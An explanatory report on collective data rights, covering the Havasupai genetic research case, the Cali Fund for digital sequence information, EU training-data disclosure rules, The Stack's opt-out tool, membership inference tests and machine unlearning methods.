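Group harm reaches people because they belong to a group, whether or not they took part in the research. A paper reporting inbreeding among the Havasupai affects the reputation of every member. Research tracing their ancestors to Asia contradicts the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon, and members feared it could weaken their claim to the land.

Individual consent cannot prevent this harm, because a donor can consent only for herself, and the finding also describes her cousin who refused. Withdrawal does little to reduce the harm, just as removing one elder's recordings would barely change a speech model. Suppose 100 donors give blood, each with two copies of a gene, and 80 of the 200 copies, or 40%, are a variant linked to some disorder. If a woman with two copies of the variant withdraws, the figure becomes 78 out of 198, or 39.4%. The paper's conclusion about the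 tribe would be the same, and it would still apply to her and to the several hundred members who never gave blood.

US research rules gave the tribe little protection. Under these rules, the ethics boards that approve studies should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, as a risk of the research. The rules often do not cover research on stored samples without names, but removing donors' names does not protect a tribe named in a paper's title.

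The usual answer is to ask the group for consent as well as the individual. The Havasupai have an elected council that can give or refuse it. However, a council's refusal can also stop a member who wants to take part, perhaps because she has the disease being studied. Many groups that geneticists study, such as the speakers of a language spread over several countries, have no council. The revised US rules, in force since 2019, do not override tribal laws that give research participants further protection. This leaves the choice to tribes that have a government, but does not help unrecognised groups.

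### Sequences without a known source

A company that wants to collect a plant in another country usually needs that country's permission and has to agree on how to share the benefits. If the plant's genetic sequence, which negotiators call "digital sequence information", is already online, the company can simply download it. Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, describes the Cali Fund as an attempt to close this loophole.

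Tracing is difficult because a company designing an enzyme may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries, and the product may closely resemble none of them. Governments acknowledged in the fund's founding decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), that data on geographical origin are "often incomplete or unrepresentative". They therefore tied payment to the use of sequence data in general, instead of tracing which country supplied each sequence.

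The fund applies to publicly available sequences, unless the people who supplied the original material agreed on other terms that still restrict the data. It would not have helped the Havasupai, because the Convention's members confirmed in 1995 that the Convention does not cover human genetic resources. The fund is for the genes of plants, animals and microbes.

### Which companies should pay, and how much

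The founding decision lists sectors that may benefit from sequence data: pharmaceuticals, food supplements, cosmetics, animal and plant breeding, biotechnology, sequencing equipment, and information and technical services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". A company in one of these sectors should pay if it uses sequence data directly or indirectly and its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public databases and public research institutions are exempt.

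The AI clause clearly covers a company that trains a protein-design model on public sequences and sells access to it. It might also cover a general chatbot developer whose training set includes scientific papers containing sequences, if that counts as indirect use. Governments have not settled what "indirect use" means, and in October 2026 negotiators were still proposing to collect views on it.

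The founding decision also says that operators of "databases tools and models" that depend on sequence data should, if they make the data publicly available, tell users that commercial use may require a payment. A developer that releases only a model's weights could argue that this does not apply to it, because it has published no sequences.

The rate is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. With profit $P$ and revenue $R$, the contribution $c$ is

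$$c = 0.01\,P \quad \text{or} \quad c = 0.001\,R$$

A hypothetical company with $15 million in assets, $200 million in revenue and $12 million in profit exceeds the sales and profit thresholds, so it should pay. It owes $120,000 at 1% of profit or $200,000 at 0.1% of revenue. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10% of revenue, and the profit method is cheaper only below that margin. AstraZeneca, a British drug company, had revenue of about $54 billion and pre-tax profit of about $8.7 billion in 2024, according to Dwyer, a margin of 16%. It would owe about $54 million on revenue or $87 million on profit.

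The decision does not specify who chooses the method. If companies choose, a company making a loss can pick the profit-based method and owe nothing, however much it earns from sequence data. This would exempt many young AI companies that are spending heavily to grow.

Governments have also not settled which income counts. In a letter to ministers for talks on 28 October 2026, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the president of that year's conference, COP17, asked whether companies should use their total income or could choose to count only income from products that use sequence data. If a quarter of the invented company's revenue came from such products, counting only that revenue would reduce its contribution on revenue from $200,000 to $50,000.

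Companies are not required to pay into the Cali Fund. Dwyer reports that negotiators considered "shall" but settled on "should", although many African and Latin American countries wanted a binding rule. The United States, where many of the largest biotechnology and AI companies are based, never ratified the Convention. The decision only invites countries, including the United States, to encourage their companies to pay.

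### Who receives the money

At least half of the Cali Fund should support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify for themselves, "where appropriate" and subject to national law. This money can go through governments or directly to institutions that these groups choose. The rest of the fund is for developing countries, mainly for conservation, research and the ability to use sequence data.

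Indigenous peoples and local communities also hold 7 of the 24 seats on the steering committee, while governments hold 15 and UN bodies hold two. The committee decides by consensus, so these seven members can block a proposal that the governments support. The seats give communities a share of control over the fund, but no say over how companies use the sequences.

*Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the conference president's draft decision of October 2026 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, contains a provisional formula for early payments. Of the half for developing countries, 20% would be shared equally among all of them, 10% would favour poorer countries, and 70% would be divided according to an index of each country's biodiversity. Of the half for Indigenous peoples and local communities, 90% would go to those in developing countries, divided by the same formula,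 and 10% to those in developed countries.

If the fund held $150 million, communities in developing countries would receive $67.5 million and those in developed countries $7.5 million. Māori groups would share the smaller sum with communities from every other developed country. A people's share would also not depend on how often companies had used sequences from its land.

### What companies have paid

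A 2024 analysis for the Convention estimated that the fund could raise between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The fund opened in February 2025 and received its first payment that November, $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation and is too small to meet the thresholds. Chandrasekhar and Dwyer (2025), in *'Cali Fund' aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*, report that TierraViva's chief executive, Paul Oldham, called the payment an "ice-breaker". Oldham's research had helped negotiators draw up the list of sectors. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company that had pledged to contribute, had paid nothing by then.

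At the end of 2025, the Cali Fund held $997, after $7 in interest and a $10 administration fee, and had paid nothing out, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). By October 2026, three companies had contributed a total of $7,085, according to AFP figures in EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). That total, collected over 20 months, is about a seventh of the $50,000 that a single company just above the sales and profit thresholds would owe by either method.

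### The October 2026 conference

The countries in the Convention had planned to set the thresholds, the rates and the formula for sharing out the money when they met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Their preparatory talks in Nairobi in August had been tense. Many developing countries complained that officials had not been transparent in putting the fund into operation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 12 August 2026* (2026).

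The president's draft postponed most of these decisions to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. It reaffirmed the rates of 1% and 0.1%, but still as indicative rates, and proposed a new working group to develop the scheme. It allowed no payments before the 2028 meeting unless the fund reached $150 million. Three companies of AstraZeneca's size could contribute that much in a year, but at the present rate of contributions Indigenous communities would receive nothing before 2028.

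Countries approved all the major texts on 31 October, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), which described the Cali Fund as nearly empty. Negotiators may have changed details of the draft before adoption. In its closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity listed almost $2 billion in other new money for nature but did not mention the fund.

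### Returning samples and paying without tracing

The two remedies need different evidence and give different people a say:

| | Havasupai settlement | Cali Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of origin | Researchers' records and publications naming the tribe | None, beyond a company's use of sequence data |
| Who could claim | The tribe and individual donors, in separate lawsuits | Nobody; governments and community institutions receive shares |
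| What they get | The remaining samples, $700,000 and other help | At least half of whatever companies pay; nothing so far |
| Power to stop the use | Over the returned samples only | None |

Scientists had reasonable objections to the Havasupai outcome. Stored samples can answer questions that nobody thought of when the donors signed, and asking everyone again may be impossible after 20 years, when some have died. Researchers also feared that universities would avoid working with tribes that need medical research. These concerns apply less to the Havasupai, because the researchers knew the community and could have gone back to ask its council. The tribe's success also depended on chance, because it might never have learned what had happened if Tilousi had not attended the thesis defence.

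The Cali Fund can raise money without anyone finding out about a particular use of data, but only if companies choose to pay. Dwyer reports that the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a trade group, calls the rates unrealistic and says they could slow innovation. The drug company GSK would prefer subscriptions to sequence databases. Siva Thambisetty, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, thinks trade bodies fear setting an unwelcome precedent. She told Chandrasekhar and Dwyer that these groups would be more credible in their complaints if they encouraged large firms to start paying.

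Evidence for the innovation objection is limited. A consultancy working for the British government compared a compulsory levy on profits with a flat fee and a subscription. It predicted that all three would harm competition and innovation, but that the levy would do the least harm. No country had tried such a levy on this scale.

Companies have a better argument about legal certainty. A company that pays gets a certificate, which should free it from further requests for money under the scheme that year. But countries kept the right to make their own laws on benefit-sharing. *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments* (Ramakrishnan, 2024) reports that India secured late changes to help developing countries protect their sovereign rights over genetic resources. A company could therefore pay the fund and still face a demand from a national government.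 The certificate will protect companies better if governments agree to recognise it, but a country that does so gives up some power to make its own deals.

Indigenous peoples object that they cannot refuse the use of sequences, even if every company pays. The founding decision acknowledges the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples but does not mention free, prior and informed consent. A company with a certificate can use the sequence of a plant without the consent of the people who regard it as sacred. Some farmers' organisations also object that companies can still patent products based on the sequences, which may restrict the use of seeds that the farmers developed. June Rubis, who represents Indigenous peoples and local communities in Asia on the steering committee, told Chandrasekhar and Dwyer that the fund was about sharing power as well as money.

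Paying without tracing makes most sense for sequences whose source nobody can recover, because otherwise there would be no payment at all. It makes much less sense as a substitute for consent where a record of origin exists. The founding decision partly reflects this, since databases should require people who submit new sequences to name the country of origin, if they know it, and to indicate any traditional knowledge involved. But a country's name does not identify the people whose land or knowledge was used, and the records for sequences already in the databases will often remain incomplete.

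## Finding out whether material was in a training set

The Cali Fund does not require proof of use, but a community that wants a developer to delete its recordings, or wants a say over the model, must first show that the developer trained on them. For the Benin Bronzes, the record of one raid served as proof that hundreds of objects had been looted. Developers rarely leave such a record, though OpenAI did publish Whisper's training hours by language. Without one, a community can look for a legally required disclosure, search the training set if it is public, or run statistical tests on the finished model for signs that it was trained on the material.

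### What the EU requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. This applies to any such model on the EU market, including open-weight ones, but probably not to a model that only transcribes speech, like Whisper. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

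Developers must follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out. How much they disclose depends on how they got the data. The invented coastal people with 120 hours of recordings online could learn the following:

| How the developer got the recordings | What it must publish | What the coastal people could see |
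|---|---|---|
| Its own scraper | The kinds of website, and the domain names in the top 10% by amount of content | Their domain name, if their site is large enough |
| A public dataset | The name, if the dataset exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type | The dataset's name, so that they could search it |
| A licence from a broadcaster or archive | Whether it licensed any data, and of what type | Nothing that identifies the broadcaster |
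| A private dataset from another company | The name if it is already public, otherwise a general description | Probably nothing |

A site with 120 hours of sound might well be in the top 10%, but a site with a few pages of hymns would not. If the volunteers had uploaded the recordings to a video platform, the list would show only the platform's name. The 3% rule also favours large collections, since a developer that used 100,000 hours of public audio would not have to name any dataset under 3,000 hours.

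Developers must also describe the languages in their data, with a focus on the EU's official ones. That helps speakers of Irish more than speakers of the Sámi languages, which are spoken in Sweden and Finland but aren't official EU languages. For audio, developers only have to say whether they used under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, or more, which is far less detailed than OpenAI's table for Whisper.

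The Commission does not require a list of individual works, because it considers that this would go beyond a summary and it wants to protect trade secrets. It recommends, but does not require, that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. A community could ask about its own site, but a developer might not accept that the community has a legitimate interest in someone else's site.

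### How detailed the published summaries are

Developers have disclosed less than the template asks for. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found five summaries, none from a major developer. The paper also presents a scoring system with 242 checks for transparency and usefulness, which the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has since applied to every summary it can find.

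By 7 August 2026, days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries of AI training data. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most stated that they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but not which edition. Knowing the edition would let a community look for its own pages in that crawl. The lab gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summary lists no scraped domains, so readers cannot use it to confirm or refute the claim.

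The count has since risen to 80, and 46 more models lack a summary they appear to need, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. The best grades went to small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which suggests that the template can produce useful summaries, though the leading companies also have more lawsuits to worry about.

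A small community could therefore recognise itself in a summary only rarely, mainly when it has its own website and the developer lists domains in full. That may improve. The lab reports that the AI Office is investigating whether summaries comply. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had also sent information requests to dozens of AI companies by 1 September, but these followed safety incidents and may have little to do with training data. As part of its review of copyright rules, the Commission is examining whether right holders have enough access to information about training data, and the review could lead to a proposal in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

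### Searching a training set: The Stack

If a developer publishes its training set, anyone can search it for their own material. The best-documented example is The Stack, a collection of source code from GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. BigCode, a research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released The Stack in October 2022.

The following month BigCode launched a tool called Am I in The Stack. A programmer enters a GitHub username and sees which of that user's repositories, or project folders, are in the set. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) explains that the tool provides a link for sending a removal request through GitHub, and that the request is valid if it comes from the account that owns the repository. The programmer therefore needs no other proof of where the code came from or of their right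 to ask for its removal.

BigCode applied the requests it had received by a cut-off date to each new version:

| Version | Opt-outs before the cut-off | Model that BigCode trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (October 2022) | None | None |
| 1.1 (December 2022) | 9 requests; 138 repositories removed | SantaCoder |
| 1.2 (March 2023) | 44 people in total | StarCoder |
| 2 (2024) | 91 users and organisations; 1,561 repositories removed | StarCoder2 |

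*SantaCoder* (2023) reports that the nine people in the first round owned 299 repositories, but BigCode had already left out 161 of them because of their licences. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that BigCode removed 22,066 files before training StarCoder2, a few thousandths of one percent of the source code.

So few programmers may have opted out because they did not mind, or because they had never heard of The Stack. Hughes and colleagues describe interviews and workshops with 50 people, none of whom wanted to leave the dataset, but most of them were from North America and Europe and worked in research or software. Some programmers who did opt out said that BigCode should have asked first. Elders who do not follow AI news would be even less likely than programmers to learn of an opt-out tool in time.

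Removing code from The Stack affects only later versions. BigCode's *Datasets* explains that anyone who downloads The Stack agrees to switch to the newest version, so that opt-outs reach existing copies. By May 2023 people had downloaded it 50,200 times, and BigCode had to rely on them to update. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the dataset's page, a programmer called arborelia who had opted out wrote that BigCode itself had not updated. Version 2.1 no longer contained arborelia's code, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, on which BigCode had trained StarCoder2.

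Opting out did not change models that already existed. Hughes and colleagues call removing information from trained weights an open technical challenge, and BigCode had already published its models' weights. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that Nvidia and JetBrains also trained models on earlier versions of the dataset.

In July 2026 Hugging Face released a third version of the code dataset The Stack, with code from 224 million repositories. *The Stack v3* explains that the set includes files with no licence, whereas BigCode at first accepted only code whose licence allowed reuse. The company removes opted-out repositories before each release.

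The tool would be less useful to a community than to a programmer. It lets the account holder decide what to withdraw, so if a radio station had uploaded the coastal people's stories, only the station could withdraw them. Copies in other people's repositories would also stay in the set. BigCode's second tool, a full-text search, would help more, since searching for a line of a chant would find every copy, whoever had uploaded it. Searching by content also works when records of origin are poor, as they often are. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) reports that an audit of more than 1,800 training datasets found attribution missing from over 70% of them. But a text search cannot find recordings that have no transcript, and the developers of most leading models do not publish their training sets.

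### How a membership test works

When the training set is secret, the model is the only remaining evidence. A membership test is a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training set. It is based on the fact that training reduces a model's error on the items in the set, so the model should do slightly better on them than on similar items it wasn't trained on.

The usual measure of error is the loss. For a text $x$ of $n$ words, it is

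$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each word after reading the words before it. (Models actually work with pieces of words.) If the model gave every word a probability of one in ten, the loss is 2.3. If it gave every word a probability of one half, the loss is 0.7. For a speech recogniser, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the transcript from the sound.

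The simplest version of the test has four steps:

1. Collect items that are similar to the suspect one but that the developer cannot have used, such as recordings that have never been online.
2. Measure the model's loss on each of them.
3. Choose a threshold that only 1% of these unseen items fall below.
4. Measure the loss on the suspect item, and flag it if it is below the threshold.

The 1% is the false positive rate, the share of unused items that the test wrongly flags. The true positive rate is the share of used items that it correctly flags. A test is useful only if its true positive rate is well above its false positive rate.

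Some items have a low loss simply because they are easy to predict. A famous hymn may have a loss of 0.9 in every model. Testers therefore often compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the item, and use the difference:

$$s(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L(x)$$

If a hymn has a loss of 0.9 in both the suspect model and the reference model, the difference is zero and the test gives no evidence that the suspect model trained on it. If a rare chant has a loss of 3.4 in the reference model and 2.3 in the suspect model, the difference of 1.1 is a sign that the suspect model trained on it. The reference model must not have trained on the chant, which is hard to ensure when many developers scrape the same sites.

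Some tests also need the probabilities the model assigns to text, which many commercial services do not reveal. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes a test that needs only the text the model writes. The tester gives the model the beginning of an item, has it write several continuations, and counts how many short word sequences in them also appear in the real continuation.

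### Results on large language models

Membership inference tests perform poorly on the data large language models learn from first, which is where scraped material usually ends up. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) review earlier research in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* and conclude that the tests are largely ineffective on this data because the model typically sees each item only once. The tests flag used items hardly more often than unused ones.

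Some studies reported much better results because the items used in training differed from the unused ones in other ways. If the used items are older, or come from different kinds of website, a test can separate the two groups by date or style without detecting anything about training.

The tests work better on fine-tuning data, where the set is smaller and the developer may repeat each item. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model three times over on five collections, including Wikipedia articles and forum posts, and ran nine tests on it, which could detect the original texts. When the researchers had other language models paraphrase the texts before training, the fine-tuned models learned much the same content, but the tests performed much worse.

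The paraphrasing experiment matters most when a developer wants to hide what it used, and many do not try to. But developers also rewrite training texts with AI for ordinary reasons, and this would weaken the tests too.

### Why a collection is easier to prove than one item

Suppose a test flags 1% of unused items and 20% of used ones. These rates are invented, and 20% is probably too high for a large model trained on each item once. The test is 20 times as likely to flag a recording the developer used as one it did not. If other evidence suggested an even chance that the developer used a recording, a flag raises the probability to 95%. If other evidence suggested a 1% chance, a flag raises it to only 17%. If the test does not flag the recording, the community learns little, because the test misses 80% of used items.

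Now suppose the coastal people test all 1,000 recordings they put online. If the developer used none of them, the test should flag about 10, and it would rarely flag more than 20. If the developer used all of them, it should flag about 200. These counts are so far apart that the people could be almost certain which had happened, even though they could not be sure about any one recording.

They could also estimate how much the developer used. If it used a share $f$ of the archive, the expected number of flags is

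$$1000\,(0.01 + 0.19 f)$$

so 105 flags would suggest that it used about half.

Even a weak test can be useful when applied to a whole collection. If a test flagged 2% of the items used in training and 1% of those not used, it would flag about 20 items in a fully used archive of 1,000, compared with about 10 if none had been used. If none had been used, it would flag 20 or more only about once in 300 times.

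The most important assumption in these calculations is that the false positive rate is right for this archive. If the testers set the threshold using English radio broadcasts, the rate for elders' stories in another language could be quite different. If the true rate were 20%, an unused archive would also produce 200 flags. The coastal people have a good way to check this, because 280 of their 400 hours were never online. If the test flags 1% of the recordings they kept back and 20% of those they published, the difference is hard to explain without training. But the two groups must be alike. If the volunteers uploaded only the clearest recordings, the test might be detecting good sound. Communities that are still digitising could avoid this problem by choosing at random which recordings to publish first.

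The calculations also assume that the results are independent. They may not be, because sixty elders made these recordings, about 17 each, and some voices may be easier for a model than others. In the extreme case, the test would flag either all of an elder's recordings or none. An unused archive would then produce more than 20 flags about one time in eight, so the weak test would prove little. Two hundred flags would still require the test to wrongly flag the recordings of twelve elders, which is very unlikely.

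Testers must also set the threshold and choose the recordings before they see any results. If they tried nine tests on twenty models and reported only the best result, it could look impressive by chance alone. Copies elsewhere are also a problem because, if the same songs are on a museum's website, the test might show that the model learned the songs but not that it learned them from this archive.

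### Whether a test can serve as evidence

The main objection is that nobody outside the company can measure the false positive rate directly. That would require a copy of the model trained the same way but without the disputed material, and only the developer could make one. *As If We've Met Before* (2025), which proposes a new test for copyrighted files, lists the lack of confirmed examples as a challenge, since developers rarely disclose what they used. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) argues that such tests can also be manipulated, because someone who controls part of the training data can plant items that make them give the wrong answer. The recordings a community kept back partly answer the objection about false positives, but not the one about manipulation.

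Getting a model to reproduce an item is stronger evidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies this approach to DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose training data is undisclosed. It treats extracted text as evidence of training only after extensive checks for false positives, and it makes claims about particular passages, not whole books. Trivial text, such as lists of numbers or endlessly repeated phrases, does not count. Completing a count to twenty in Passamaquoddy may show only that a model has learned the numbers, but reproducing fifty words of an unpublished story is much harder to explain unless the model was trained on it. Most recordings would not pass this test, however, because models memorise mainly what appears repeatedly in their training data.

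Courts have had little need for either method so far. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about books, the judge relied on documents and the company's own admissions. They argue only that membership tests are insufficient on their own. A result like 200 flags where 10 were expected could still give a judge good reason to order a developer to disclose its sources. The Commission's notice refers right holders to a 2004 EU directive under which courts can order an infringer to provide information. But the directive protects holders of intellectual property, who may not include the coastal people.

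## Machine unlearning: what can be removed from a model

A community may want its recordings removed from a model if it can show that the developer trained on them. Deleting the files is simple but does not change the model's weights. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Developers can do this reliably by retraining the model without that data, which takes less computation if they prepared for deletions before the first training run. For existing models, they mostly have quicker methods that make the material harder to extract but may not remove what the model learned from it.

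### What counts as unlearning

The goal is a model that nobody has trained yet. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it in terms of a training set $D$ and a forget set $F$, the part of $D$ whose influence the developer wants to remove. The target is what training on the rest, $D \setminus F$, would have produced. Because training involves chance, that is a range of possible models, some likelier than others. Unlearning is exact if it gives every outcome the same probability as retraining would:

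$$\Pr[\,U(w_D, F) \in A\,] = \Pr[\,w_{D \setminus F} \in A\,]$$

Here $w_D$ stands for the weights trained on the full dataset, $U$ for the unlearning procedure, $w_{D \setminus F}$ for the retrained weights, and $A$ for any set of possible models.

Approximate unlearning allows a gap between the two sides. One common version, which comes from privacy research, requires that

$$\Pr[\,U(w_D, F) \in A\,] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\,w_{D \setminus F} \in A\,] + \delta$$

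and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an outcome that has a 20% chance after retraining must have a chance between 18.1% and 22.1% after unlearning. Researchers may measure the gap in other ways, for example by comparing outputs instead of weights, but the comparison is always with retraining.

Under this definition, a correctly unlearned model may still produce material from the forget set, which a community might not expect. If a song from the coastal people's archive is also on a museum's website, and the forget set covers only the archive, a retrained model would still learn the song from the website.

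The definition also covers skills the model gained from the material. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission. The model's failure to answer those problems after unlearning is weak evidence that unlearning worked, because the solutions may also have made it better at mathematics in general. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, the unlearned model must lose it too. By the same reasoning, a speech recogniser that learned a language only from the archive should lose the language.

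A model without the archive may also generate false information in its place. Yoon and colleagues accept this as an expected result of removing information. It could be a new harm to a people that already objects to false accounts of itself, as Hmong Heritage did at the July 2026 UN meeting.

### Why refusing to answer is a different goal

Yoon and colleagues complain that researchers also use "unlearning" for methods that change what a model outputs, whether or not they remove what it learned:

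- lowering the probability of particular outputs;
- scrambling the model's internal signals on a topic, so that its answers become unreliable;
- overwriting one fact with another;
- training the model to answer "I don't know";
- filtering requests or outputs without changing the weights, as when a user sets the probability of Whisper's Māori marker to zero.

These methods suit some complaints. The families who own the restricted chants mostly want outsiders not to hear them, and a working block would achieve that. Yoon and colleagues agree that blocking is often enough when the only concern is what the model outputs. Blocking does much less for the elders who object that a company used their ordinary speech, because the company could block every request in their language and still keep what its model learned about long vowels from their recordings, which might improve its products in related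 languages.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a filter has to recognise what it blocks, and usually learns to do so from examples. To stop a voice generator from singing a restricted chant, the community might have to give the developer a clean copy of the chant.

Removing data also does not guarantee that a model will stop producing similar content. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers left out copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. Its training set still contained personal photographs in which the character appears, and the model can draw him. A developer could likewise remove every photograph that a community took of a ceremony and find that the model had learned to depict the ceremony from tourists' pictures.

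Critics of the strict definition say that it is useless for the largest models, because nobody will retrain one just to provide a comparison. Yoon and colleagues answer that a developer that won't retrain should name the best substitute it has, such as a smaller retrained model, or say that it is only blocking outputs. A community offered "unlearning" can ask which model the company compared the result with.

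### Exact methods and what they cost

The simplest exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data to be removed. BigCode did something similar when it removed opted-out code from The Stack before training its next model. Retraining loses only what the deleted data contributed, but Bogen and colleagues call it often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models because the developer discards all earlier training. Developers can reduce the cost by handling many removal requests in one run.

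Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed sharded training as a cheaper alternative. It works in four steps:

1. The developer splits the training set at random into $S$ parts, called shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing.
3. To produce an answer, the models vote, or the developer averages their predictions.
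4. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

The developer can also train each shard's model on its data in slices, saving the weights before adding each new slice. To delete an item, the developer then retrains only from the weights saved just before the item's slice was added. For a single random deletion, slicing speeds up retraining by at most a factor of 1.5 on average.

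With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining one model out of 20. The saving disappears quickly as deletions accumulate, because each new one probably falls in a shard that the earlier ones missed. If $K$ deletions fall at random, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)$$

Ten deletions touch about 8 of the 20 shards, and 50 deletions touch $20 \times (1 - 0.95^{50}) \approx 18.5$. Bourtoule and colleagues found no gain from sharding in their experiments once the number of requests exceeded about three times the number of shards. One elder from the coastal archive has two hours of recordings, or 240 clips. If the developer had scattered those clips at random, her request alone would almost certainly touch all 20 shards, so sharding would not reduce retraining.

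The accuracy loss depends on how hard the task is. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. They handled 8 deletions from shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast, losing less than two percentage points of accuracy in both cases. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, they handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too few examples of each category. (Here they counted an answer as right if the correct category was among the model's five best guesses.)

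Sharding reduced accuracy much less when the researchers started from an existing model. They took a model trained on ImageNet and split only the new data, 60,000 smaller images in 100 categories, into ten shards. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points when only the model's first guess counted, and by under one point when any of its top five guesses could be correct. However, sharding protects only the new data. A community whose photographs were in the original training set would still need the developer to retrain the first model.

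#### Grouping data by community

Collective requests require so much retraining because the data is scattered across shards. If the developer put the whole coastal archive into one shard, removing all 14,400 clips would mean retraining one of the 20 models. If the archive were also the last slice of that shard, the developer could return to weights saved before training on it and repeat at most one round of training.

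Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea. They imagined three countries whose residents differed in how likely they were to ask for deletion, and grouped together those most likely to ask. This left the developer with less to retrain, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. They also warned that grouping people by their likelihood of objecting might make predictions less fair, since those who distrust a system most may be the ones it already serves badly.

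That warning is serious for a small language. If only one of 20 models was trained on the language, the other 19 will outvote it whenever a speaker uses the system. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists low accuracy as a limitation of sharding when the shards hold different kinds of data. Sharding also causes trouble when there is little data. In the experiments in *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP* (2022), a sharded text model trained on only a portion of the data did much worse than an ordinary one, probably because each model overfitted its slice. *SAFE Machine Unlearning With Shard Graphs* (2023) describes a compromise in which shards share some information. This improves accuracy considerably, but each deletion then takes somewhat more computation.

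*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a newer design that avoids the vote. Its language model is made of separate modules, and each data owner can train one on its own data without handing the data over. A router sets how much each module contributes to an answer. A user can leave out any module without further training, and no other owner's module was trained on its data. Combining a module trained on public data with modules from other owners improved results by 41% on average, relative to the starting level. The combined model also did better than a similar model trained on all the pooled data with the same amount of computation.

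This design is closest to what Te Hiku and the Passamaquoddy say they want, since the owner keeps the recordings and can withdraw what the model learned from them. It works only for data the owner contributed as a module. If a scraper had already copied the recordings into the public part, leaving out the community's module would not remove them. If the community let the developer publish its module, other people would keep their copies.

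#### Replaying a recorded training run

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a different approach, in which the developer records a training run in enough detail to repeat it. The record lists the items in each batch, the random numbers used, and the size of each step. The developer also saves the weights periodically. To delete an item, the developer loads the last weights saved before training reached that item and repeats the rest of the training with a blank in the item's place.

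X compared each replay with a separate run that had the same blanks. They matched in every number, including for a model with about 2.8 billion parameters from which X deleted a random 5% of the training items. But that replay took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run, so it saved almost nothing. The first deleted item came near the start, and the replay had to repeat everything after it. If $m$ deletions fall at random in a run, and the developer has saved the weights at the ideal moment, the share of the run to repeat is about

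$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

Deleting one item can mean repeating half the training run, and deleting twenty can mean repeating 95% of it. Deletions near the end of the run require less retraining. In a smaller model, X deleted 1% of the items from late in the run and had to repeat only 41% of the steps. A developer that expected objections to some material could therefore train on it last.

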